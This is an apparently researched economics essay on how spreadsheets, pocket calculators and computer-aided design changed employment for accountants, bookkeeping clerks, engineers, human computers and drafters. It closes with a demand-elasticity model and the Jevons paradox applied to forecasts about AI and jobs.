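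Even so, the clerks' share of employment fell far too much for changes in job labels to explain, from nearly one worker in 50 to about one in 150. Their share stopped growing in the 1970s, before the spreadsheet. In the census figures, it had already dropped from 2.13% to 1.85% by 1980, though in the household survey it held steady from 1972.

The table also leaves out some people who did bookkeeping under other job titles, and several of those jobs were shrinking before VisiCalc. The census counted 67,000 operators of bookkeeping and billing machines in 1970 and 37,000 in 1980. Over the same decade, the number of calculating-machine operators fell from 37,000 to 18,000, while the number of computer operators tripled.

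*Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reviewed thirty years of evidence and projected that new technology would not reduce demand for clerical jobs. The number of clerical workers kept rising until the end of the century, although their share of employment slipped. The projection therefore held up reasonably well for clerical workers as a group, but it was a poor guide for bookkeepers.

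### Do the Planet Money figures hold up?

Planet Money's figure of 600,000 more accountants closely matches the household survey, in which their number rose from 1.05 million in 1980 to 1.65 million in 2010.

Planet Money's figure of 400,000 lost clerks is harder to confirm. In the household survey, the loss was about 600,000 by 2010 and about 900,000 by 2022, close to the million that George gives in his essay for Andreessen Horowitz. But the government also surveys employers, who reported between 1.5 and 1.7 million bookkeeping clerks through the 2010s. Measured from the 1980 household figure, that would be a loss of 200,000 to 400,000. Planet Money's figure lies between the results of the two surveys and is reasonable as a rough estimate.

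The two surveys differ partly because households describe their own work, while employers assign each job on the payroll to a category. In 2022 employers reported about 1.5 million clerks and 1.4 million accountants, while households reported about 1 million clerks and 1.6 million accountants. Self-employed accountants, whom the employer survey leaves out, account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that some people call themselves accountants or office managers while their employers class them as bookkeeping clerks. If this has become more common since 1980, the household survey exaggerates both the rise in accountants and the fall in clerks.

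Adding the two occupations together avoids this problem, because a change of title from clerk to accountant doesn't affect the total. In the household survey, the total was 2.95 million in 1980 and 2.94 million in 2010, so the number of people working in accounting grew only if clerks are left out. Planet Money's figures, by contrast, imply a combined gain of 200,000. Total US employment rose by more than 40% over the same period, so the two occupations' share of American workers fell from about 3.0% to 2.1%. By 2022 it was about 1.7%.

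### Accountants grew faster before 1980

If cheap recalculation set off a boom in accounting, one would expect accountants to have multiplied faster once they had it. The opposite happened.

| Period | Accountants, growth per year | All workers, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 1972–1980 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1983–2000 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 2000–2010 (across a break) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

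Between 1972 and 1980 the number of accountants grew by 46.6%, more than twice as fast as total employment. From 1983 to 2000, as spreadsheets spread from enthusiasts to practically the whole profession, the number of accountants grew only half a percentage point a year faster than the number of other workers. Growth also slowed in absolute terms, from about 42,000 additional accountants a year in the 1970s to about 29,000 a year from 1983 to 2000.

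Even the highest available count for 2000, the recoded census's 1.80 million, does not show a boom. Growth from the household survey's 1.05 million in 1980 to that figure was 2.7% a year, still well below the rate of the 1970s.

The number of accountants had been growing for as long as anyone had counted them. In the Census Bureau's series, accountants and auditors rose from 23,000 in 1900 to 118,000 in 1920 and 238,000 in 1940, with an increase in every decade, including the Depression. Evans is therefore right that the number of accountants kept rising through a century of office machines. The record fits his claim much better than Maksymov's claim that the spreadsheet was the turning point. Growth after 1980 might have been even slower without the spreadsheet, but comparing dates cannot settle that.

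### Counts that measure something else

Some writers report much faster growth. MediaPost's *Programmatic Automation Will Create Jobs, Just Like Spreadsheets Did* reports that accounting and bookkeeping jobs rose 74%, from 299,000 in 1979 to 520,400 in 1989, and presents this as growth in jobs for accountants. But the household survey showed over a million accountants in 1980, so the 299,000 figure cannot include all of them.

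The explanation is in MediaPost's wording, which calls accounting and bookkeeping one of the fastest-growing "industries". Its source, *The 1980's* (Plunkert, 1990), is an article about employment by industry. An industry is a group of firms that sell the same thing, so the accounting, auditing and bookkeeping services industry includes everyone employed by an accounting firm, even receptionists, but excludes accountants who work for other kinds of firms, such as carmakers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* breaks the industry's workforce down by occupation, starting with managers.

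Most accountants worked outside the accounting industry. Leon found that only about 30% of the accountants added between 1972 and 1980 went into professional services, which include hospitals and schools as well as accounting firms. Another 20% went into manufacturing, and the rest went into government, banking, wholesale trade, insurance and other fields.

The industry can also gain jobs when the total number of people doing accounts stays the same or falls. This can happen if a manufacturer closes its accounts department and pays an outside firm to do the work, which moves jobs from manufacturing to the accounting industry. Plunkert's article describes a decade in which services and retail trade added three-quarters of nearly 19 million new jobs while manufacturing shrank, so some of the growth in accounting firms may have come from such outsourcing.

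This may also explain Maksymov's claim, which Klein repeats, that the number of accountants has quadrupled since 1979. Four times the household survey's figure for 1980 would be over four million accountants, more than twice as many as any official count has found. But four times the industry's figure of 299,000 is about 1.2 million, and CPA Trendlines' *Tax & Accounting Firms Lead U.S. Economy in Growth Rates* (2015) reports that the accounting and bookkeeping industry passed one million jobs in 2015, so it is quite plausible that the industry quadrupled by the mid-2020s. If that is where the claim comes from, it counts the clerks at accounting firms and leaves out most accountants. Klaas's claim that the number of accountants "almost doubled" fits the figures for the occupation much better, since they rose from 1.05 million in 1980 to a peak of about 1.94 million in 2019.

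### The clerks themselves

Leon reports that nearly 93% of bookkeepers in 1980 were women, up about five percentage points since 1972. One in three bookkeepers worked in wholesale or retail trade, but their numbers were growing fastest in other industries, notably in doctors' offices. In the 1980 census, black women in clerical jobs were less likely than other women in clerical jobs to be bookkeepers. So the people whose jobs were about to become scarce were mostly white women, and many probably worked for small businesses that had never owned a mainframe.

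The number of clerks in the household survey fell by about 250,000 from 1983 to 2000, then by more than 400,000 over the next ten years. The spreadsheet is unlikely to have caused such late losses, but cheap ledger software was spreading through small firms in the 1990s, which may help explain the timing. The recession of 2008 and 2009 and the new classification of 2003 must account for part of the later fall, but the series is too coarse to separate their effects.

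No source here tracks individual clerks over time, so the number who lost their jobs against their will is unknown. If people work for about forty years and their ages are evenly spread, around 2.5% retire each year. Between 1983 and 2000 the number of clerks fell by about 0.8% a year. Employers could have made that cut without dismissing anyone by replacing two of every three clerks who retired, and many clerks also left for other reasons. Weinberg had found this pattern in the first offices with computers. After 2000 the number fell by about 2.8% a year, slightly faster than retirement alone would allow.

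The age of bookkeeping clerks is also weak evidence of a gentle decline. In recent years the typical clerk has been about 50, roughly eight years older than the typical American worker. An occupation ages when employers stop recruiting and existing staff stay on, but clerks may also be older because people take up bookkeeping late, perhaps as part-time work after raising children.

Some bookkeeping clerks surely became accountants, but the figures suggest that the change happened mostly between generations, and it began before the spreadsheet. Women held about 21% of accounting jobs in 1972 and 36% in 1980, and they took two-thirds of the new ones in between. By 2000 they were a majority. A young woman who was good with figures might have become a bookkeeper in 1960, while a similar woman in 1980 might have taken an accounting degree. This was good for the younger woman but made no difference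 to a bookkeeper of 50 without a degree.

New software created other work for a few people. Klaas describes Caroline Olsen, who had used Peachtree at a previous employer and started a business installing it for local firms and teaching their staff to use it. The business grew by word of mouth until most of her clients switched to QuickBooks, which was cheaper and easier to use. One case proves little about clerks in general, but it shows that newer software can take away work that earlier software created.

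### Was bookkeeping deskilled?

In *From Taylorism to Ms Taylor*, Cooper and Taylor (2000) argue that even British clerks who kept their jobs may have found the work getting worse. They note that nearly all research on accounting is about qualified accountants, although clerks made up 78% of Britain's 1.3 million accounting workers in 1998, almost twenty years after VisiCalc. About three-quarters of those clerks were women.

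Their argument begins with the bookkeeper of the mid-nineteenth century, usually a man, who handled the whole process from order to payment. He knew the customer and could judge whether the firm would pay. As companies grew, managers divided this work, so one clerk might post sales invoices all day while another handled purchases. A clerk who saw only invoices could not tell whether an order was unusual, because someone else kept the customer's payment history. Managers could also count invoices per day and errors per clerk, which was not possible when one person used judgement over the whole account.

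Cooper and Taylor take the theory behind this from Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer who argued in 1974 that employers separate the planning of work from its execution so that they can pay less and control more. Braverman was criticising the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who had recommended roughly that under the name of scientific management. Cooper and Taylor analysed more than 1,000 advertisements for bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the Glasgow Herald between 1974 and 1996. They conclude that most accounting work had become less skilled, and that the extra pay bookkeepers once earned for their skill had almost disappeared.

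This account of the division of labour is convincing, and it also helps explain automation. A programmer can automate invoice posting much more easily once managers have separated it from the rest of the job and written rules for it. On this account, managers made bookkeeping routine before offices had computers. Offices were applying Taylor's methods by 1917, when the most advanced equipment on most desks was a typewriter.

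Job advertisements are weaker evidence of how skill changed. They show what employers asked for, which may differ from what the clerks went on to do, and these came from one newspaper in one city. Cooper and Taylor also treat deskilling as a tendency over decades that many things can interrupt, so a clerk whose work became more interesting would not count against it. They note that some small organisations still employed bookkeepers of the old kind, because a firm with few invoices cannot divide the work among several people.

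Bookkeeping software might instead raise the skill needed by the average remaining clerk, even though the occupation needs far fewer people. Once a program does the posting, the tasks left for a clerk are more likely to be unusual ones, such as a disputed bill or a payment that matches no invoice. Job advertisements up to 1996 would show only the start of that change, since QuickBooks was then five years old.

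Cooper and Taylor expected the process to reach the professionals next: as companies outsourced their accounts, junior and middle-level qualified accountants would probably lose their jobs, while senior ones would carry on much as before. In the United States, at least, the number of accountants kept rising for nearly twenty years after Cooper and Taylor wrote.

### The fall after 2019

The number of accountants then fell by 340,000 in five years, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited by UCLA Anderson Review. That drop of about 18% erased more than a third of the gain since 1980. Accountants made up a slightly smaller share of all workers in 2022 than when VisiCalc was new.

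Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting majors fell from 22% of new business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10% to 16%. These figures don't show whether students were avoiding the profession or employers needed fewer accountants.

The fall may also be smaller than it looks. It appears in the household survey, but the survey of employers shows the number of accountants rising from about 1.3 million in 2019 to about 1.4 million in 2022. Both could be right if the people who left were mainly self-employed. The pandemic may also have distorted the household survey by making households harder to interview. But the 600,000 accountants gained after 1980 come from the same survey, so it would be inconsistent to cite that gain and ignore the 340,000 lost since 2019. Generative AI does not explain that loss, because the household count was already down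 to about 1.6 million in 2022 and the new models came into wide use only at the end of that year.

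## What happened to engineers, and to the people who calculated and drew for them?

The United States had about 540,000 engineers in 1950 and nearly two million in 2010, so calculators and computers did not end engineering. But the profession grew fastest while engineers still used slide rules. In the 1970s, when the pocket calculator replaced the slide rule, the number of engineers grew slightly more slowly than the workforce. The people who had calculated for engineers by hand lost their occupation, and there came to be far fewer drafters per engineer.

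### Slide rules and rooms of computers

Until the early 1970s, an engineer's own calculating tool was usually a slide rule, a ruler with a sliding middle strip. On its logarithmic scales, the distance from 1 to any number is proportional to that number's logarithm. Adding logarithms multiplies numbers, so to multiply 2 by 3 the user moves the strip until its 1 is opposite the 2 on the fixed scale, then reads the answer, 6, opposite the strip's 3. The user has to work out where the decimal point goes, and most people can read only about three digits. In Computational Complexity's *The Calculator Transition* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls his father saying that engineers in the 1950s measured their prowess by how many digits they could get.

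Three digits of precision were enough for many designs, but a wind-tunnel test produced far more readings than one engineer could work through. The Langley laboratory in Virginia was the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of NASA in 1958. Langley hired human computers, all of them women, to do the calculations. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) covers their history from the first pool of five in 1935.

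Most of the work had three steps. During a test, liquid rose and fell in a board of glass tubes as the air pressure changed, and a camera photographed it. A human computer first read the levels off the film and wrote them on a worksheet. She then applied the necessary formulas, using a slide rule or a desk machine such as the Friden, which could multiply and take square roots. Finally, she plotted the results on graph paper, and the engineers used them to design the next test.

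Langley's engineers had originally done all this work themselves. According to a 1942 report, the computers did more in a morning than an engineer could do alone in a day. They were also paid less, with a junior computer earning $1,440 a year and a junior engineer $2,600. Yet most of the women had degrees, and former computers recalled that Langley often hired similarly qualified men as engineers. The laboratory had therefore made calculation much cheaper before it owned an electronic computer, by dividing the work and paying women less.

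Langley had 75 computers in 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946. Many were former schoolteachers, for whom even the lower grade meant a large pay rise. Rowena Becker, for example, had earned $550 a year teaching in North Carolina. The 1942 report, also described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018), put the computers' average age near 21 and noted that married women could be hired. During the 1940s Langley also began hiring black women with degrees, in a segregated section called the West Area Computers. The laboratory's whole staff grew too, from 940 in 1941 to 3,220 in 1945. Wartime aircraft research created the work for both engineers and computers, and cheap arithmetic helped them keep up with it.

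### What became of the human computers

NACA acquired an electronic computer from Bell in 1947. It ran calculations from punched tape, and a group of women under Sara Bullock programmed it. Ten years later IBM released Fortran, a programming language that let engineers write formulas in something close to ordinary algebra. But the change was slow. Langley was still hiring women as computers in 1967, and human computing continued there into the 1970s.

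That gave some of the women time to move into other jobs. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, Holland writes, most male engineers distrusted the early machines and dismissed programming as women's work. They handed the new IBM computers to the women, who became the laboratory's first programmers. Some of the West Area Computers became engineers, programmers and managers, according to Scientific American's *The Story of NASA's Real "Hidden Figures"*. Christine Darden, whom Langley hired in 1967, had already studied programming in college. After five years of computing and programming without a promotion, she transferred to research on sonic booms, and eventually earned a doctorate and became an engineer.

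Marc Weber of the Computer History Museum describes a harsher outcome in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (2021), writing that electronic computers made the human ones "jobless". Both accounts could be true of different women, and neither includes a count. McLennan and Gainer rely partly on interviews with former computers, several of whom stayed for decades. A woman who left in 1955 because there was less to calculate would be harder to find and less likely to appear in a history of the laboratory.

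Conditions at Langley were also unusually good. Many of these women had degrees in mathematics or science, and their employer was expanding to compete in the space race, so they were more like the accountants who moved into computing in Weinberg's study than like the clerks. Few employers of human computers outside government research probably offered as many other technical jobs.

Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* is much more optimistic, arguing that the jobs "multiplied" because NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber the human computers it employed in the 1960s. It gives no figures, though the comparison is probably right. But it compares three modern occupations with one old one, and it starts in a decade when NASA had already moved much of its calculation to machines. It is also little evidence of what happened to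 the original human computers, since most of the people now in those jobs were not yet born when Langley stopped hiring women to calculate.

### The pocket calculator

Engineers were still using slide rules after twenty years of electronic computing. Mainframes were good for long calculations that somebody had already programmed, but a slide rule was more practical when an engineer wanted a quick answer at a desk or on a building site.

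According to Hewlett-Packard's history of the HP-35, a marketing study in early 1971 predicted that few people would buy a pocket-sized scientific calculator and advised the company to make it as big as a typewriter. Bill Hewlett, the company's co-founder, wanted one that would fit in his shirt pocket. The HP-35 came out in 1972, weighed nine ounces, and could calculate logarithms and trigonometric functions to as many as ten digits at the press of a key.

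The HP-35 cost $395, or about $2,200 in 2015 money. The Henry Ford's *Sparking Innovation* reports that HP hoped to sell 10,000 in the first year and sold 100,000. It exaggerates slightly in adding that engineers gave up the slide rule practically overnight. HP sold just over 300,000 in three years, enough for about a quarter of the country's engineers if nobody else had bought one. Many of the rest must have waited for cheaper rivals such as the SR-50 from Texas Instruments, which did nearly everything the HP-35 did for less than half the price, according to the Computer History Museum's *Power in Your Pocket*.

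Calculators were central to engineering only briefly. In the University of Houston's *A Failure to Adapt*, the engineering professor John Lienhard remembers objecting in 1972 that students with calculators would never learn to use their slide rules. He was right, but it did not matter. By the late 1970s his colleagues were writing books on programmable calculators, and desktop computers replaced those calculators almost as soon as the books were finished. This leaves less than ten years in which to look for the calculator's effect on jobs separately from the computer's.

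The pocket calculator's effect may have been small in any case. By 1972 computers had already taken over much of the calculation that engineers used to hand to other people. The calculator mainly saved engineers some of their own time, and most of their work was not calculation.

### How many engineers there were

In the Census Bureau's historical series, the number of engineers rose from 38,000 in 1900 to 297,000 in 1940 and 1.23 million in 1970. This thirtyfold increase came before the pocket calculator. The series ends in 1970, and later counts classify jobs differently. The National Science Board has used census data to count only college graduates in narrowly defined scientific and engineering occupations, which leaves out the many engineers who learned on the job. A series of this kind gives lower totals but covers the decades when the calculator and computer-aided design arrived.

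| Year | All engineers (millions) | Share of all workers | Graduate engineers (millions) | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0.54 | 0.9% | | |
| 1960 | 0.87 | 1.3% | 0.69 | 1.1% |
| 1970 | 1.23 | 1.5% | 1.05 | 1.4% |
| 1980 | | | 1.31 | 1.4% |
| 1990 | | | 1.82 | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 2.28 | 1.8% | 1.92 | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 1.95 | 1.4% | | |

The 2000 figure of 2.28 million engineers comes from census data recoded to the occupations of 1950. The 2010 figure comes from *The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018), which used a newer survey with newer categories. The apparent loss of 330,000 engineers between 2000 and 2010 may only reflect this change of definition. It is safer to say that engineers' share of the workforce rose quickly until 1970 and has since stayed between 1.4% and 1.8%.

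The graduate series shows the timing more clearly.

| Period | Graduate engineers, growth per year | All workers, growth per year | New tools | Defence spending on engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 4.3% | 1.8% | Mainframes and Fortran in wide use | High, with contracts peaking in 1968 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.2% | 2.4% | Pocket calculators | Cut sharply, then rising from the late 1970s |
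| 1980–1990 | 3.3% | 1.8% | Desktop computers, computer-aided design | Rising until the mid-1980s |
| 1990–2000 | 0.5% | 1.1% | Better design software | Falling after the Cold War |

In these figures, the number of engineers grew faster than the number of other workers in the two decades when the government was buying a lot of engineering, and more slowly in the other two. New tools arrived in all four decades. If the calculator increased demand for engineers, the increase was too small to offset whatever else was happening in the 1970s.

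As with accountants, job growth looks stronger when you count the industry rather than the occupation. Jobs in engineering and architectural services firms rose by about 140% between 1972 and 1995, to 800,000, but some of that growth was probably due to outsourcing. Professional services firms employed 14% of engineers in 1980 and 25% in 2010, and Kuehn and Salzman think outsourcing is the likely reason.

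Even these firms slowed down in the 1990s. Goodman (1996), in *The software and engineering industries*, attributed the slowdown partly to lower defence spending and partly to sophisticated software that had automated more of the work. This directly challenges the optimists, because at least one economist who examined the industry at the time thought better tools were holding down the number of jobs. But he listed several causes, and defence cuts alone could have caused much of the slowdown.

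### The slump that came before the calculator

Engineers had their worst years since the war just before the HP-35 went on sale. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reprinted in Science for the People's *Engineering Unemployment*, the number of employed engineers peaked at 1,220,000 in 1969 and fell to 1,163,000 in 1971. Their unemployment rate rose from 0.8% to 2.9%. (The table gives 24,000 unemployed engineers for 1971, but a rate of 2.9% implies about 35,000, so one of the two is wrong.)

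Science for the People, a magazine by left-wing scientists, thought these figures far too low and accused the Nixon administration of choosing a flattering survey over social-security and tax records. Kinn (1971), in *The present status of engineering employment*, reported a very similar rate of 3.0% from a survey of engineering society members. Such surveys could easily miss engineers who had stopped paying their dues after losing their jobs. Science for the People's *Unemployment of Scientists and Engineers* cites an estimate by a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that 60,000 of the country's million engineers, or 6%, were out of work. The rate may therefore have been twice the official one, though one dean's round number is not strong evidence either.

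People at the time had little doubt that cuts in defence and space spending had put engineers out of work. *Time* reported that the annual rate of new defence contracts had fallen from a peak of $42.3 billion in 1968 to $34.4 billion, and that the Pentagon expected $28 billion a year later. Kinn found the highest unemployment among aerospace and electronics engineers, where such cuts would hit. A machine that took over engineers' calculations would have threatened civil and mechanical engineers as well. *The Market for Professional and Technical Workers* also cites a general recession and a large rise in the supply of highly educated workers. Across all professional and technical occupations, employment grew by only 68,000 during 1970, on a base of 11 million.

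Engineers worried in the 1970s about a surplus of engineers, but automation was hardly part of that worry. A writer for IEEE-USA InSight, the magazine of an engineers' association, recalls that until the 1970s people saw engineers only as the cause of technological unemployment, never as its victims. As he remembers it, nobody had yet suggested that engineers' own inventions might put them out of work.

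The slump also affected the supply of engineers for years afterwards. Snitzer (1972), in *Engineering Enrollment Down Sharply*, reported that the country had 26,000 fewer engineering students than a year earlier. The first-year class of 1971 was 18% smaller than 1970's and 25% smaller than 1967's. The 1971 class would normally have graduated in 1975, when nearly every engineer who wanted a calculator could afford one. Kuehn and Salzman describe a recurring cycle in which students respond to the current job market, which has changed by the time they qualify.

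We can't isolate the calculator's effect on the number of engineers in the 1970s. Defence contracts, university enrolments and the wider economy all changed sharply within a few years of 1972, and any of them could have had a larger effect than the calculator. Writers who use calculators to reassure people about AI, such as the one at the World Economic Forum, don't try to separate these causes, so they are arguing from timing alone. The timing would actually count against them, because growth in the number of graduate engineers fell by half that decade, but it would be just as wrong to infer from this that calculators reduced demand for engineers.

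Government budgets continued to matter long afterwards. In surveys between 1993 and 2013, Kuehn and Salzman found that 35% to 40% of engineering graduates working as engineers either worked for a government or had government contracts or grants supporting their work. Changes in government spending can therefore make the profession grow or shrink, whatever tools engineers use.

### Drafters and technicians

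Computer-aided design (CAD) changed drafters' work more than the calculator changed engineers' work. Canadian Consulting Engineer describes an older routine in which an engineer marked changes by hand on a paper plan and a drafter redrew it to the proper standard, in ink on plastic film. The plan went back and forth until both were satisfied. A CAD program stores the drawing as lines and shapes that users can move or copy, so a correction no longer requires a new drawing, and the engineer can often make it without a drafter.

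In the mid-1980s a national panel on engineering employment asked about 350 employers how much difference computer-aided drafting and design made. The 107 that replied put the average gain in productivity at 100% for drafting and 50% for design, according to the National Academies' *Formal Mail Survey of Employers of Engineers*. A 100% gain meant a drafter could do the same work in half the time, a much smaller saving than the 80% of hours that Garrett had passed on in 1965. The panel did not choose a scientific sample, and fewer than half of the employers had formally evaluated their systems, so these figures are largely managers' impressions.

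The table below uses census figures for 1950 to 1970. The later counts of drafters are federal figures that Athens Tech, a technical college in Georgia, passes on to prospective students. Its *Drafting Technology* gives the count for 2008, and later editions give the counts for 2012 and 2019.

| Year | Drafters | Drafters per 100 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 136,000 | 25 |
| 1960 | 219,000 | 25 |
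| 1970 | 294,000 | 24 |
| 2008 | 251,900 | about 13 |
| 2012 | 199,800 | about 10 |
| 2019 | 200,900 | |

The ratios for 2008 and 2012 are rough because they use the number of engineers in 2010 and combine different surveys, but the change is far too large to be a counting error. For twenty years employers had one drafter for every four engineers, and forty years later they had one for every eight or ten. At the old ratio, the engineers of 2010 would have worked with about 470,000 drafters.

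These figures skip the years between 1970 and 2008. The number of drafters may have risen well above 294,000 before it fell, since CAD became common only in the 1980s. The collapse in building caused part of the drop after 2008, because almost half of all drafters worked on architectural and civil drawings. But their numbers had not recovered by 2019, after a decade of economic growth. In 2008 the federal government projected that drafters' jobs would grow by 4% in ten years, but a fifth of them were gone by 2012.

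If each drafter could produce twice as much, a third fewer drafters could still have produced about a third more drawings than in 1970, not counting those that engineers now drew themselves. So cheaper drafting probably led to more drawings, but the increase was too small to keep as many drafters employed.

Technicians test materials and equipment, build prototypes and collect measurements for engineers. The census counted 104,000 testing technicians in 1950, 281,000 in 1960 and 471,000 in 1970, though new categories account for perhaps 65,000 of the later increase. There is no equally good figure for recent years, but Kuehn and Salzman's comparison of 1980 with 2010 uses a 2010 total of about 2.45 million, half a million more than their count of engineers alone. The extra people are probably engineering technicians, who appear in the same comparison. If so, the number of technicians barely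 grew in the forty years after 1970, whereas the census count had more than quadrupled in the previous twenty.

### Bigger designs from the same number of people

Engineers used much of the saved labour to attempt designs that nobody could have completed by hand. In Discover's *Will Computers Replace Engineers?*, Terry Heng, a senior vice president at Motorola, described working about twenty years earlier on a team designing a 4-bit microprocessor, a very simple computer chip. The team took almost 12 months to lay it out, which means drawing where every component and connection goes. He said that by the time of the article a computer could do this in less than ten minutes.

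If companies had kept making the same chip, they would have needed hardly anyone to lay it out. But chips grew from a few thousand transistors in early 4-bit designs to 42 million in the Pentium 4, which Intel began selling in 2000. No team could have drawn that by hand in a lifetime. The repeated testing that Hill described in 1967 was an early example of work growing in this way.

We can't tell from Heng's story whether more ambitious designs kept more engineers in work, because he did not say how many engineers Motorola employed before or after. Testing a thousand versions of a part instead of three takes far more computing, but it may take no more engineers, since the computer does the additional calculations.

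Manufacturing is the best test because it employed about half of all engineers in 1980. Kuehn and Salzman found that manufacturers employed 1,071,700 engineers in 1980 and 1,077,400 in 2010, while their output rose by almost 80%. If those totals include technicians, as they seem to, the number of engineers alone may have risen somewhat while the number of technicians fell. Manufacturers cut their total workforce by more than a quarter over the same period. A 1980s panel, whose views appear in the National Academies' *Engineering and Social Dynamics*, had expected CAD to displace engineers from manufacturing but leave them as a larger share of its workforce. The panel was right about the share, but the total number of engineers did not fall.

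Pay in the later years supports the same conclusion. The median engineer's pay rose 3%, from about $90,500 in 2005 to $93,600 in 2014, both in 2014 dollars. Kuehn and Salzman take this small rise as a sign that demand was growing in only a few fields. Petroleum engineers' pay rose the most, by 25%, during an oil boom.

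## When does automating part of a job lead to more jobs?

Automating part of a job adds jobs to an occupation if the service gets cheaper, customers buy much more of it as a result, and people still have to do some of the work. These conditions can hold for decades and then stop, so the same kind of automation that once added jobs can later remove them.

### How strongly customers have to respond

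The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases of a service rise when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant at e, cutting the price to a fraction p of its old level multiplies purchases by p^(−e). If the price halves, purchases rise by 41% with an elasticity of 0.5, double with an elasticity of 1, and quadruple with an elasticity of 2.

Suppose a firm sells financial forecasts that each take ten hours of an accountant's time, six of them spent on calculation. A spreadsheet cuts the calculation time by 90%, to 36 minutes, so a forecast now takes 4.6 hours. Call the labour per forecast a, as a fraction of what it was before, so that a = 0.46. Suppose also that wages stay the same and that competition keeps the price equal to the cost of the labour. The price then falls to a as well, and the firm sells a^(−e) times as many forecasts. Employment is the labour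 per forecast multiplied by the number of forecasts:

employment = a × a^(−e) = a^(1−e)

| Elasticity (e) | Forecasts sold (before = 1) | Employment (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.21 | 1.47 |

In this example, all of customers' money goes on wages, so employment rises only if they spend more on forecasts in total than before. That happens when the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy nearly 50% more forecasts, but a third of the accountants still lose their jobs.

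The drafters are a rough real example. With computers, they probably made about a third more drawings in 2012 than in 1970. If the price of a drawing halved and nothing else changed, that implies an elasticity of about 0.4. The economy also grew a great deal over those years, which would have raised demand for drawings at any price, so the response to price alone may have been even weaker.

The same reasoning applies to accounting as a whole. The United States had about as many accountants and bookkeeping clerks combined in 2010 as in 1980, so the extra accounting that Americans bought roughly offset the labour that computers saved. Some of that extra accounting came from a larger economy and new regulations, not from lower prices. Unless prices fell much less than labour costs did, this suggests an elasticity below 1 for accounting in general, even if it was higher for forecasts and what-if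 questions.

A demand elasticity of 1 keeps the number of jobs steady only if the workers' pay makes up the whole price. Suppose the pay of the junior accountants whom Gallemore thought he could cut from ten to two makes up 30% of the price of an audit. Saving 80% of their time lowers the price by only 24%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the firm sells 51% more audits but needs 70% fewer juniors. The elasticity would have to be nearly 6 to keep all of them. Senior staff, whose tasks have not changed, would have 51% more work. This is one way cheaper record-keeping could have helped accountants and hurt clerks, since both worked on the same accounts but the software took over mainly the clerks' part.

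Wages don't usually stay fixed either. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) lists the supply of labour among the factors that determine how automation affects employment. If demand for engineers jumps and a new engineer takes four years to train, employers bid up the pay of existing engineers. The price of engineering then falls less than the formula implies, and the number of jobs also grows less.

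### When the machine takes over almost everything

If e is above 1, a^(1−e) keeps rising as a gets smaller, so employment would grow without limit as labour per forecast approached zero. That is absurd, and it happens because the example treats the machine as free. Suppose that each forecast also needs software and equipment costing c, as a fraction of the old price. The new price is a + c, and

employment = a × (a + c)^(−e)

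The table uses an elasticity of 1.5 and a machine cost of 0.05.

| Labour per forecast (a) | Price | Forecasts sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the machine) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.46 | 0.51 | 2.7 | 1.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 17.2 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 31.6 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 68.0 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 89.4 | 0 |

As a falls, employment rises until a = c/(e − 1), which is 0.10 here, and then falls. While labour makes up most of the price, saving labour lowers the price nearly in proportion, and customers buy more. Once the machine makes up most of the price, there is little labour cost left to cut. Between a = 0.10 and a = 0.01, the labour in each forecast falls by 90% but the price falls by only 60%, so sales rise fourfold but each forecast needs only a tenth of the labour. When a reaches zero, the firm sells 89 times as many forecasts as at the start and employs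 nobody to make them.

So partial automation can add jobs that nearly complete automation later removes, even if customers' behavior doesn't change. An occupation that has grown for years as its tools improved may be close to its peak, and you couldn't tell this from its employment record alone.

Amodei's example of a job that is 90% automated corresponds to a = 0.10, which is the peak in this table only because of the numbers chosen. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same machine cost, employment at that point would be 0.26. If the machine's cost, c, is above about 0.15, no amount of automation raises employment when the elasticity is 1.5, because the price never falls far enough.

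### Where the Jevons paradox fits

In *The Coal Question*, Jevons (1865) began with workers the argument now called the Jevons paradox, although people usually present it as an idea about coal that others later extended to workers. He wrote that new machinery puts labourers out of work for a time, but the cheaper products sell so much better that employment eventually grows. His example was seamstresses. He thought the sewing machine had often raised their earnings a lot and had perhaps never left them worse off, but he gave no figures for them.

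Jevons did have figures for coal. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have been making at least thirty times as much iron. Jevons explained that a furnace that needs less coal earns more profit, which attracts new capital to build more furnaces. These bring down the price of iron, people buy more of it, and the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save. Cheaper iron can't have been the only reason output grew, since Britain was also building its railways in those years.

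In terms of the formula, the paradox occurs only if demand is elastic enough for total use of an input to rise when each unit of output needs less of it. Recent writers often assume that this will happen. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, argues that AI will expand legal work because cheaper services bring in more of it. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports Slok's similar prediction but rightly objects that lawyers and accountants may already be meeting most of the demand for memos and financial models. The answer probably differs between services, even within the same firm. A company that must have its accounts audited once a year will not buy a second audit because the price has halved, but it might well ask for ten forecasts instead of one.

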